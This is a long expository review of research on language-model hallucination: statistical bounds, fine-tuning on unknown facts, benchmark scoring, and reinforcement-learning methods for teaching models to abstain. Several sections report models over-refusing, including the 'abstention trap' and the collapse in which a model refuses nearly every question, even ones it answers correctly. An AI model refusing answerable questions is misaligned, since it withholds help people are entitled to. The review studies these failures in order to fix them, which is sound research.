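In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the lead author's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. Despite this instruction, it gave a different date in each of three attempts (3 July, 15 June and 1 January). All three were wrong, as the correct date is in autumn. Checking whether the answers agreed would have caught the error.

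Models learn to guess for several reasons. In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, they learn to imitate text whose writers mostly knew the facts. Developers then fine-tune them on example answers, some of which contain facts the models never learned. Most benchmarks also give no credit for declining to answer.

### Facts that appear only once

In an obituary, the words "She was born on" are followed by a date, and almost never by an admission that the writer doesn't know it. A base model that predicts such text well must put nearly all its probability on dates, even if it can't tell which date is right.

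In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) derived a minimum error rate for calibrated models on arbitrary facts, which are facts that no rule can predict. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the release year of *The Shining* as an example.

The first step is to estimate how many birthdays the training text lacks. If we remove one birthday statement from the text, that person's birthday will still appear elsewhere unless the statement was its only mention. The share of birthday statements that are only mentions therefore estimates the chance that one more statement from the same source would give a birthday not yet in the text. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

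If the estimate is 20 per cent, a model that predicts the source well gives about 20 per cent of its probability to birthdays it has never seen. For each of those people, the model has no information to distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to wrong dates.

Kalai and Vempala considered a model that produces statements without being asked anything. Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They prove that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

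error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, each of which pairs a question with an answer or an abstention. The singleton rate, s, is the number of questions that have an answer in exactly one example, divided by N. E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is.

Suppose the training text has 100 million birthday examples, 20 million of which are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then s is 0.2, the second term is 2/364, or about 0.005, and the third is about 0.015. A perfectly calibrated model must therefore get at least 18 per cent of birthday questions wrong. At the same level of confidence, the original version of the bound gives no useful minimum here, because it subtracts 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones, and 300/364 is about 0.82, which is larger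 than s.

The bound requires only fairly weak calibration. For birthdays, it concerns the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/364. Their total probability under the model should match their total in the source of the training text, and δ is the difference between the two. If the totals differ, scaling all these probabilities up or down together would reduce the training penalty, so ordinary pre-training tends to remove the difference.

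The other conditions are stricter. Every question has a single right answer, which is random, independent of the answers to other questions, and can be written in only one way. All the training examples are true, and people ask each question as often as it comes up in training. Kalai and colleagues expect real models to do worse, because real text contains errors and states the same fact in many ways.

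### What the bound leaves open

The guaranteed errors concern facts that the training text never states. Facts stated once are used only to estimate how many unstated facts there are. Kalai and colleagues also prove that the bound is nearly tight. A model could remember every fact it saw, including those it saw once, guess at random about the rest, and have an error rate close to s. Errors from limited storage or failed recall add to this minimum.

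Kalai and colleagues illustrate the bound with birthdays. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, they say, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of them. But s is a share of mentions, not of distinct facts, and the two can differ widely. In Gottesman and colleagues' link counts, 23 per cent of linked Wikipedia entities receive exactly one link, but these links are at most 2.3 per cent of the total. If facts come up in questions as often as they do in the training text, the average error rate that the bound guarantees may be small. It is larger for types of fact that people seldom repeat, and Kalai and Vempala show that their bound applies to each type separately.

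Kalai and Vempala give scholarly references as an example of a type of fact with few unavoidable errors. Most papers appear in several indexes, CVs and bibliographies, so there is no statistical need for a model to invent references. The fabricated ones that Smith and colleagues collected must have other causes, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one. Their bound also doesn't fit GPT-5's failures on WikiProfile well, since Calderon and colleagues found that the model had encoded 95 per cent of the WikiProfile facts.

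*Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala's framework defines a fact narrowly, as any statement that the source of the training text could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacks.

The bound doesn't make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never errs because it uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It is badly calibrated as a predictor of text, since people who write about birthdays rarely say that they don't know them. Its large δ cancels the errors that the inequality would otherwise guarantee. Developers can therefore reduce hallucinations by making a model a worse predictor of its training text. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports doing this deliberately by concentrating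 probability on facts that the model has learned well.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

After pre-training, developers fine-tune a model on questions with good answers, often written by people who looked them up. Several researchers have suspected that this teaches a model to answer without knowing. If the model has stored nothing about a village but training rewards it for naming its founder, it may learn to produce a plausible name.

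Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on a base version of Google's PaLM 2. They first had to find out which facts the model already knew. For each question, they wrote ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen sample questions and answers. With each prompt they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, 170 answers in all, and sorted the questions into four categories:

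| Category | Most probable answer | Random samples | Share of questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Right with every prompt | Any result | 24 |
| Maybe known | Right with some prompts | Any result | 23 |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17 |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36 |

This scheme tests recall, so a fact labelled "unknown" may still be stored in the parameters. But the label predicts behaviour well. After fine-tuning on other questions, no version of the model answered more than 3.2 per cent of the unknown test questions correctly.

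When half of the fine-tuning examples were unknown, the model learned the known ones quickly and the unknown ones slowly. Test accuracy peaked at 43.0 per cent, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. As it learned the rest, accuracy fell to 38.8 per cent. The test questions differed from the training questions, so the model was becoming less able to recall facts it had learned in pre-training.

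The damage was much greater when all the examples were unknown. Accuracy on highly known test questions fell from 95.6 per cent at the best stopping point to 55.8 per cent after 50 passes through the data. When all the examples were "maybe known", accuracy stayed above 97 per cent. Unknown examples about one kind of fact, such as where a place is, also increased errors on other kinds, such as who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model was probably learning a general tendency to give answers that its existing knowledge did not support.

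Either stopping training early or removing the unknown examples avoided most of the harm. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta similarly took care to match the fine-tuning data for Llama 3 to what the models already knew.

### Forgetting or a habit of guessing

The original study used a single model, but later groups have found the same effect in others. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with up to 8 billion parameters. In the smallest model, accuracy on facts it had known well peaked at 93 per cent, then fell by about 15 points as it learned unknown facts. With 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, which contain new facts only incidentally, accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak and ended 2.6 points below where it had started.

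Kaplan and colleagues disagree with the earlier explanation that the model learns a general habit of answering without knowledge. They taught a model the countries of invented places. Some had names built from real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. A general habit would reduce accuracy on real places equally in both cases. With a million new facts, the name-like places reduced it by 39 points and the identifiers by at most 4. With 10,000 facts and intermediate kinds of name, the loss grew steadily with the similarity between the model's activations for the new names and those for real cities.

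The new facts seem to overwrite old ones stored in a similar way, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes the model more likely to place Milan there. The comparison isn't quite decisive, because a guessing habit learned on strings like Loc_fcfb46ee might not carry over to names that look like cities. But the researchers also found that a model can learn unknown facts with little harm. Adding a penalty for departing from the outputs of an earlier copy of the model cut the loss from 15 points to 2, while the model learned almost as many new facts.

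Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that fine-tuning on unfamiliar people weakened a model's attention to the name in a question, and that a few familiar examples at the end of training restored it. Accuracy suffered most when every example of one type of fact, such as where someone went to university, was unfamiliar. Accuracy on that type then fell by more than half, even for people the model knew. They worked mainly with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and repeated key experiments on models with up to 32 billion parameters.

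These studies explain why a model begins to get familiar facts wrong. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied how a model handles questions it could never answer. During fine-tuning, the model can't find the right answer to such a question, but it can still reduce its loss by learning what the answers usually look like. Kang and colleagues proposed that it guesses this way whenever a later question is unfamiliar.

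They tested the idea on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C, in equal numbers. On new questions, the model moved towards an even split between B and C as the questions became less familiar, whatever the right answer was. With TriviaQA, they varied the answers to the unfamiliar training questions:

| Fine-tuning answers | Replies to unfamiliar test questions |
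|---|---|
| True answers to every question | Mostly wrong answers |
| "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions only | Mostly "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" answers, spread without regard to familiarity | "I don't know" about as often as on familiar questions |

To learn when to abstain, a model therefore needs examples that match the limits of its own knowledge, not just many abstentions. This makes it hard to reuse one model's fine-tuning data for another, because an answer that one model can recall may teach a smaller model to guess.

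### Scores that reward a guess

On most benchmarks, a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0. If a model's chance of being right is p, it scores p on average by answering and 0 by abstaining. Even a random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, so a model can never raise its expected score by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

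Now suppose a wrong answer costs L points. The average score for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

Abstaining still scores 0, so answering is better only if p − L + pL > 0. Rearranging gives p(1 + L) > L, and so

p > L/(1 + L)

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, call this Chow's threshold, after a paper from 1970. It is 0.5 when L is 1, 0.75 when L is 3 and 0.9 when L is 9. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

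One of Gekhman and colleagues' experiments shows how much the choice of L matters. They fine-tuned a second model with "I don't know" as the answer to every unknown example. It answered 58.7 per cent of the test questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right. That makes 36.3 right answers and 22.4 wrong ones per 100 questions, compared with 43.0 and 57.0 for the model that always answered. Their scores per 100 questions would be:

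| Cost of a wrong answer | Answer only if p exceeds | Model that always answers | Model trained to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 43.0 | 36.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −14.0 | 13.9 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −128.0 | −31.0 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, the model that gives two and a half times as many of them scores higher. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, even the second model loses points overall, because fewer than 75 per cent of its answers are right. It would need to abstain more often to avoid a net loss.

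### Whether new scores would change the models

A new benchmark scoring rule would only help if developers responded to it, because benchmarks measure models rather than train them. One response would be to use such a rule in training, which Kang and colleagues tested. They gave a model 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when it also lost 3 points for abstaining, but increasingly abstained on them when there was no penalty for doing so.

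Developers can make this change without waiting for benchmarks to change. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and abstained on 1 per cent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and abstained on 52 per cent. OpenAI released the newer model even though its accuracy was slightly lower.

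Kalai and colleagues argue that a few extra hallucination tests won't outweigh the many benchmarks that penalize abstention. They want the main benchmarks to state the penalty for a wrong answer in each question's instructions. A model could then adjust its caution to the penalty, so its developer wouldn't have to settle on one level for every test. A later version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), calls this an open rubric. The proposal is sensible, but the case that it would change what developers build still rests mostly on an argument about incentives.

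A model can apply such a threshold only if its confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Che and colleagues warn that training directly on penalised scores can make a model refuse questions it can answer.

How often users want a model to abstain is less clear. Someone trying to remember the name of a film may welcome a guess with a 40 per cent chance of being right, because they will recognise the title or can check it in seconds, but a person who needs the date of a dam failure for a legal document may prefer no answer to one with a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty for an error would depend on the harm it does, and that this harm varies too much between users and tasks for a benchmark to capture. They propose fixed thresholds as a practical substitute, but they did not measure what users prefer.

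Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks, and only WildBench doesn't grade answers simply as right or wrong. It uses tasks from real users and has a language model rate each reply from 1 to 10. They note that under its rubric, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair reply containing hallucinations. The rubric reflects the judgement of the benchmark's designers rather than of users, but it suggests that a flat refusal can look unhelpful even to people who care about accuracy. A model could instead give a less exact answer, such as "some time in autumn" rather than a date, or offer its best guess with a warning. Scoring answers only as right, wrong or abstentions gives developers little reason to train models to do either.

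## Training models to say they do not know

Training a model on an answer it cannot recall may teach it to guess, and models differ in what they can recall. Developers who want a model to abstain at the right times therefore have to find out what that model can recall. They can then rewrite its training answers to match what it knows, or let it answer freely and reward it differently for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

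### Labels made from a model's own answers

A developer first asks the model each training question, usually several times, and grades the replies. If enough replies are correct, the question counts as known to that model. Otherwise it counts as unknown. The developer then replaces the target answer to each unknown question with an abstention such as "I don't know" and fine-tunes the model on the known and unknown questions together.

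Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, published an early version of this training that asked the model each question only once. When the model got a question wrong, their main method still trained it to give the true answer, followed by "I am unsure", so the model was still learning to state facts it lacked. Later papers use the name R-Tuning for a variant that replaces the answer with "I don't know".

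Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, asked Llama 2 7B each TriviaQA question ten times and counted it as known only if all ten replies were right. By this standard, the model knew 45 per cent of the test questions. They also tried training it on labels made from two other models' replies, and repeated the method with a larger Llama:

| Model trained | Source of labels | Right (%) | Abstained, unknown (%) | Abstained, known (%) | Wrong (%) |
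|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Its own replies | 28.6 | 46.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | 18.4 | 50.7 | 27.7 | 3.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | Baichuan 2 7B | 8.9 | 53.1 | 36.4 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | Its own replies | 57.8 | 22.7 | 10.8 | 8.7 |

With its own labels, the smaller Llama gave few wrong answers, but it refused 43 per cent of the questions it had previously answered correctly ten times out of ten (19.2 of 45). One cause of this over-abstention is the strict threshold, which teaches the model to refuse questions it gets right nine times in ten. Another is that the abstention is always the same sentence, so training can easily lower the penalty by making that sentence more likely after any question.

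Cheng and colleagues recovered much of the loss with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. For known questions, the worse reply was an abstention. The trained model answered 39.3 per cent of all questions correctly, compared with 37.4 per cent when it was only instructed to admit ignorance. Abstentions on unknown questions made up another 38.6 per cent, compared with 29.6 per cent with the instruction alone.

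### Labels that no longer fit the model

Labels that mark questions as known or unknown describe the model before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning changes what the model can recall. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) measured this by training Llama 3 8B only on questions it already answered correctly and confidently. The model's correctness score rose on 69 per cent of the questions where it had started below 0.5. A developer who had labelled those questions unknown would keep training the model to refuse them, even as it became able to answer some.

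Labels can also be wrong from the start. A lucky guess makes an unknown fact look known, and a right answer in an unexpected format can look wrong. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, use a linear probe to remove doubtful examples. They train the probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions, then measure how far the activations for each remaining question lie from the probe's boundary between known and unknown questions. Among the questions nearest the boundary, the probe's AUROC is below 0.6, hardly better than chance. They therefore fine-tune only on the quarter of the remaining questions that lie farthest from the boundary, using the probe's predictions as labels.

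The score combines how well the model answers known questions with how well it abstains on unknown ones. On TriviaQA, Qwen3 8B scored 77.6 out of 100 with this method, compared with 75.0 with R-Tuning. The choice of training examples matters, since training on the quarter nearest the line gave only 73.2. A simpler filter, which kept only questions whose ten sampled answers were all right or all wrong, gave 76.2, nearly half the full method's gain over R-Tuning.

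The trade-off between caution and helpfulness remained even with cleaner labels. An and colleagues found that the model gave more right answers and more wrong ones when a larger share of its training examples had real answers, and fewer of both when a larger share were abstentions.

### Rewarding three outcomes

In reinforcement learning, a program grades the answers that the model produces during training, so the method needs no fixed labels. The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of replies to each question and gives each reply a reward. A reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative one less likely.

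*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Suppose the model replies to a question eight times, with six wrong answers and two abstentions. The average reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each abstention has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58, and the model learns to abstain on this question. If the group instead contains right answers and abstentions, the abstentions fall below the average and become less likely. With a two-way reward that gives −1 for anything but a right answer, the model would learn nothing from the first group, because all eight replies would have the same reward.

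They trained and tested two models on CRAG, a set of factual questions. Without access to documents, the models replied as follows:

| Model | Training | Right (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 40.1 | 15.4 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | R-Tuning | 25.8 | 34.7 | 39.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Two-way reward | 42.8 | 0.0 | 57.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthRL | 38.7 | 45.0 | 16.3 |
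| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 30.6 | 21.3 | 48.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | TruthRL | 24.9 | 66.4 | 8.7 |

Llama gave far fewer wrong answers and lost very few right ones, while Qwen lost nearly a fifth of its right answers. Wei and colleagues also tried labeling the questions that the original model had missed in all 256 attempts and giving +1 for abstaining on them. In tests with retrieved documents, this lowered Llama's score on CRAG (right answers minus wrong ones) from 37.2 to 32.7. They attribute the drop to the labels, which stayed fixed as the model changed.

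The reward for abstaining sets how cautious the model should be. If it is r, and answers earn +1 or −1, answering averages 2p − 1, where p is the chance of being right. The model should therefore answer only when p exceeds (1 + r)/2. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tried four values of r with two small models on medical exam questions. Each question had four possible answers and an "I don't know" option:

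| r | Answer only if p exceeds | Granite 3.3 2B: right / abstained / wrong (%) | Qwen3 4B: right / abstained / wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49 / 0 / 51 | 61 / 0 / 39 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46 / 7 / 46 | 60 / 7 / 33 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15 / 78 / 6 | 56 / 16 / 27 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 48 / 41 / 10 |

The lack of abstentions in the first row makes sense, because a random guess among four options averages −0.5, the same as abstaining. Granite abstained on every question in the last row, which makes sense only if it never had more than a 65 per cent chance of being right. Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards, from about −0.25 to 0.3, reduce errors on multiple-choice questions without severely harming accuracy. Granite's results at 0 and 0.3 contradict this, and Qwen's right answers fell from 65 per cent before training to 48 per cent at the highest reward. The test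 set had only about 100 questions, so smaller differences mean little.

A reward also has no effect on replies that a model never produces. On open-ended maths problems, Granite almost never abstained before training, and it never did after reinforcement learning with r at −0.25. Fine-tuning it first on data in which a random 30 per cent of the answers were "I don't know" fixed this. After reinforcement learning with r at −0.5, it abstained on 39 per cent of the problems. Its wrong answers fell from 54 to 26 per cent, and its right answers fell from 46 to 35 per cent.

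### How a model comes to refuse everything

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe an "abstention trap" they found in a pilot study with the TruthRL reward. Early in training, a model gets many questions wrong, so most of the groups of replies that affect abstention contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Every such group makes abstaining more likely. With batches of 64, Llama 3.1 8B soon abstained on every question. All its replies then had the same reward, so every advantage was zero and learning stopped.

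KARL, the proposed alternative, uses each group of replies to re-estimate what the model knows. If any reply in the group is right, right answers earn +1, and both wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers −1. To avoid the trap, the first stage of training uses this rule for only half of the questions. For the rest, it rewards right answers and gives 0 for wrong answers and abstentions. The second stage uses the new rule for every question. Rewarding only right answers in the first stage failed, because the model stopped abstaining and the second stage had no abstentions to reward.

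The results on Natural Questions are below. The last two columns add the score per 100 questions when a wrong answer costs one point or three:

| Model | Training | Right (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong (%) | Score, cost 1 | Score, cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | −16.6 | −127.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthRL | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 26.0 | −7.4 |
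| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 23.0 | 32.5 | 44.5 | −21.5 | −110.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | TruthRL | 11.9 | 83.0 | 5.1 | 6.8 | −3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | KARL | 26.3 | 49.5 | 24.2 | 2.1 | −46.3 |

Gao and colleagues report that KARL has the best balance in every test, but their score heavily penalises frequent abstention. If a wrong answer loses three points, TruthRL scores higher than KARL with both models. KARL's rule favours answering even when the model is usually wrong. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of being right, a group of eight replies will contain at least one right answer 57 per cent of the time, and in those groups KARL penalises abstaining as much as a wrong answer.

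Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, also adjust the incentive to the difficulty of each question. They keep TruthRL's rewards but add 1 − 2p to the advantage of each abstention, where p is now the share of attempted answers in the group that were right. They first tried adding this term to the reward itself, but that changed the group's average and weakened the signal from rare right answers. Their derivation treats 1 − 2p as the ideal reward for abstaining. Answering earns 2p − 1 on average, which exceeds 1 − 2p only when p is above 0.5, so the break-even point is the same as TruthRL's. The new term strengthens the push toward answering when p is above 0.5 and toward abstaining when p is below it.

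The measured gains are small. TIAR had a better abstention score than TruthRL on 17 of 31 subsets of AbstentionBench and better accuracy on 11 of 24, which is about what chance would produce. Each result comes from a single training run. AbstentionBench also consists mostly of questions that nobody could answer as posed, for example because they rest on a false premise, so it provides little evidence about how a particular model handles facts it lacks.

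### Why the original model does not pull it back

Developers usually add a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs, which should stop a model from drifting into total refusal. Che and colleagues show why it may not. They represent the choice between answering and abstaining by a number v, the gate, and the model answers with probability σ(v). If the model's chance of being right on a question is q and a wrong answer costs L points, training pushes the gate by

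σ(v) × (1 − σ(v)) × [(1 + L)q − L − β(v − v₀)]

The first terms in the square brackets give the average score for answering. The last term pulls the gate back towards its original value, v₀, with strength β. The factor σ(v) × (1 − σ(v)) multiplies both, and it shrinks towards zero as the model stops answering.

Suppose the original model has a gate of 2, so it answers 88 per cent of the time, and β is 0.01. When the gate has fallen to 0 and the model answers half the time, the pull back towards 2 is 0.25 × 0.01 × 2, or 0.005. At −7, the model answers about once in 1,100 attempts, and the pull is only 0.00008. The gate is more than four times as far from where it started, but the pull is 60 times weaker. The reward for answering an easy question shrinks by the same factor as the gate closes.

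The collapse happens only if answering every question loses points on average and the model can choose to abstain during training. Questions must also share the parameters that control the gate, through a signal that can vary only within fixed limits, so that losses on hard questions close the gate on easy ones too. If each question had its own gate, the model would learn to answer the easy ones and abstain on the hard ones.

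Under these conditions, Che and colleagues prove that the average training reward rises towards zero roughly as 1/t, where t is training time. Guessing loses points and refusing everything scores zero, so a developer would see the reward improve steadily as the model shifted from guessing to refusing. The proof covers a simple four-parameter gate and smooth, continuous training. It also assumes that the pull back offsets at most half of the reward's effect, and limits β and how the gate changes. An extension to whole replies requires separate parameters for answers and refusals, which ordinary transformers don't have.

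They therefore also tested real models, on a mix of easy and hard questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. In three runs of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the median probability of answering, across 500 easy questions, fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model still got 94 to 97 per cent of them right. In a control, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000.

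A single run of the 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten steps. It began answering some questions again after more than 6,000 steps. In these runs, the first token determined whether the model answered or refused, and the researchers picked questions on which answering everything would lose points. The runs show that the collapse can happen in a real transformer, but not how common it is in ordinary training.

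TruthRL avoided it. Che and colleagues suggest this may be because curated questions or retrieved documents made answering earn more reward on average than abstaining. This explanation fits less well with the tests without documents, where even the Llama trained always to answer got only 43 per cent right. Perhaps that model's gate could tell easy questions from hard ones better than the theory assumes.

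### A penalty that disappears

GRPO can also change the threshold that a developer intended. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4.5 points and an abstention earns 0, a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 4.5/5.5, or 0.82. Suppose the model rarely answers, and a group of eight contains seven abstentions and one answer. If the answer is wrong, its reward is 3.94 below the group's average and the standard deviation is 1.49, so its advantage is −2.65. If the answer is right, its reward is only 0.875 above the average, but the standard deviation is also smaller, at 0.33, so its advantage is +2.65.

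Dividing by the standard deviation has removed the penalty. Right and wrong answers have equal and opposite effects on training, as if a wrong answer lost one point, so training favours answering whenever the chance of being right exceeds 0.5. If that chance is 0.7, for example, answering would lose 0.65 points on average, yet the average advantage of an answer is +1.06.

For questions the model has a 0.5 to 0.82 chance of answering correctly, the penalty takes effect again once answers become more common, and makes them less common. The model ends up answering these questions at a rate that depends on group size rather than on the penalty. TruthRL avoids this problem because it deducts one point for a wrong answer, and 0.5 is the correct threshold for that penalty.

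### Training confidence and deciding later

Che and colleagues propose that during training the model should answer every question and report a confidence, c, between 0 and 1. Whoever uses the model then sets a threshold and hides answers whose confidence is below it. A model trained this way can't learn to refuse every question, because it has no option to refuse.

The confidence needs a scoring rule that rewards honesty. The Brier penalty is (1 − c)² if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong. For a model with a chance q of being right, it averages

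q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q)

This is lowest when c equals q, so the model does best by reporting its true chance. A rule with this property is called strictly proper.

The Brier penalty alone would encourage wrong answers, though. A model that is right 30 per cent of the time and reports 30 per cent confidence loses an average of 0.21 points. It would lose nothing if it gave an answer certain to be wrong and reported zero confidence. The reward must therefore also include points for correct answers.

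*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses such a reward, one point for a right answer minus the Brier penalty, to train models that reason before they answer. The method improved calibration on familiar and new kinds of question while keeping accuracy high, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, explains why the penalty should have an upper limit. With a logarithmic penalty, which has none, a model with an even chance of being right would lose an average of 0.69 points to the penalty and gain only 0.5 for accuracy, so it would score higher by giving a wrong answer on purpose and reporting zero confidence.

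Even with the Brier penalty, this reward gives a model little incentive to improve on questions it rarely gets right. A model that has a chance q of answering correctly, and honestly reports that chance, averages q − q(1 − q) = q² points. Raising q from 0 to 10 per cent therefore adds only 0.01 points, while raising it from 80 to 90 per cent adds 0.17. This could matter for rare entities. Che and colleagues recommend giving more than one point for a right answer. With the two points they used, going from 0 to 10 per cent adds 0.11.

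After the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen was trained this way on the same mixture of questions, the share of questions it answered above the threshold rose from 47 to about 80 per cent, its accuracy rose from 43 to 69 per cent, and its average Brier penalty fell from 0.27 to 0.22. The 7-billion-parameter model ended with an accuracy of 94 per cent and a penalty of 0.05. In these runs, a linear probe on the model's activations supplied the confidence, so the results don't show that a model could learn to state its confidence as reliably in words.

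Setting the threshold afterwards lets one model serve people with different needs. Putting the desired level of caution in the prompt also allows this. Cheng and colleagues trained a model to follow such an instruction, and *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) adds a sentence to each prompt stating the reward for abstaining, from 0.2 to 0.8.

### New topics, new formats and obscure questions

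A model that has learned to abstain on one set of questions should also do so sensibly on others. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B only on Natural Questions and then tested it on BioASQ, which covers biomedicine, and ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Dividing right answers by all the answers given shows whether the model chose well which questions to answer:

| Training | BioASQ: answered (%) | Of those, right (%) | ARC: answered (%) | Of those, right (%) |
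|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7 | 56 | 99.7 | 82 |
| R-Tuning | 34.4 | 81 | 12.2 | 84 |
| TruthRL | 43.0 | 91 | 81.9 | 88 |
| KARL | 67.2 | 86 | 90.9 | 88 |

All three methods carried over to the new topic. On the new format, however, R-Tuning made the model refuse 88 per cent of the questions, and it was hardly more accurate on the rest than before training, so it had not learned which questions to refuse. Wei and colleagues found a worse result on school maths problems. The original model solved 83 per cent of them, but after R-Tuning it refused 91 per cent and got only 27 per cent of its remaining answers right. The model trained with TruthRL solved 85 per cent and abstained on 3 per cent.

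Zhang and colleagues described refusal as a general skill that carries over between tasks, but their own results were mixed. On subjects left out of training, their 13-billion-parameter model ranked right answers above wrong ones better than ordinary fine-tuning did in both sets of questions, but their two smaller models did so in only one set each. According to *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), which trained small models on questions about dates and periods, reinforcement learning made the models overconfident, and abstention was hard to carry over to other kinds of question. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites evidence that further fine-tuning can erode a model's ability to abstain.

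A model that succeeds on a new topic may have learned which questions look hard rather than whether it knows the answer, since a question about an obscure enzyme looks hard in any data set. If only the look of a question mattered, Mistral's labels should have worked about as well as Llama's own in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, but they led to fewer right answers and more needless refusals. However, Mistral's labels also contained more abstentions, which could explain much of the difference.

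Questions that all look hard make a better test. An and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA and tested it on SimpleQA, where most questions are obscure. They scored it from 0 to 100 on how well it abstained on questions it could not answer, and separately on how well it answered those it could. Their method raised the abstention score from 64, for a model only told to admit ignorance, to about 95. The answering score rose only from 15 to 18–19. The model had learned to refuse obscure questions in general, but was still poor at picking out the few it could answer.

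*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers a way to separate the two explanations. It uses a model's confidence and the question's difficulty to predict whether the model will abstain, then checks whether adding the question's wording or the availability of outside information improves the prediction. Running this analysis before and after abstention training would show whether the training had tied refusals more closely to the model's confidence or to the question's wording. The same comparison would be useful across languages, because the main training experiments discussed here used English questions, and Llama 3.1 8B hedged far more often in Arabic than in English even without abstention training.

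## Training models to look things up when memory fails

A model that abstains on an obscure question avoids giving a wrong answer, but the user still has no answer. If the model can search Wikipedia or the web, it may find one. In retrieval-augmented generation, the usual method, a program finds passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. The model can then use facts it never stored or can't recall, including facts newer than its training text, which a lookup table inside the network would not contain. But searching takes time and money, and a poor passage can lead the model to give a wrong answer when it would have answered correctly from memory.

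### When a search pays for itself

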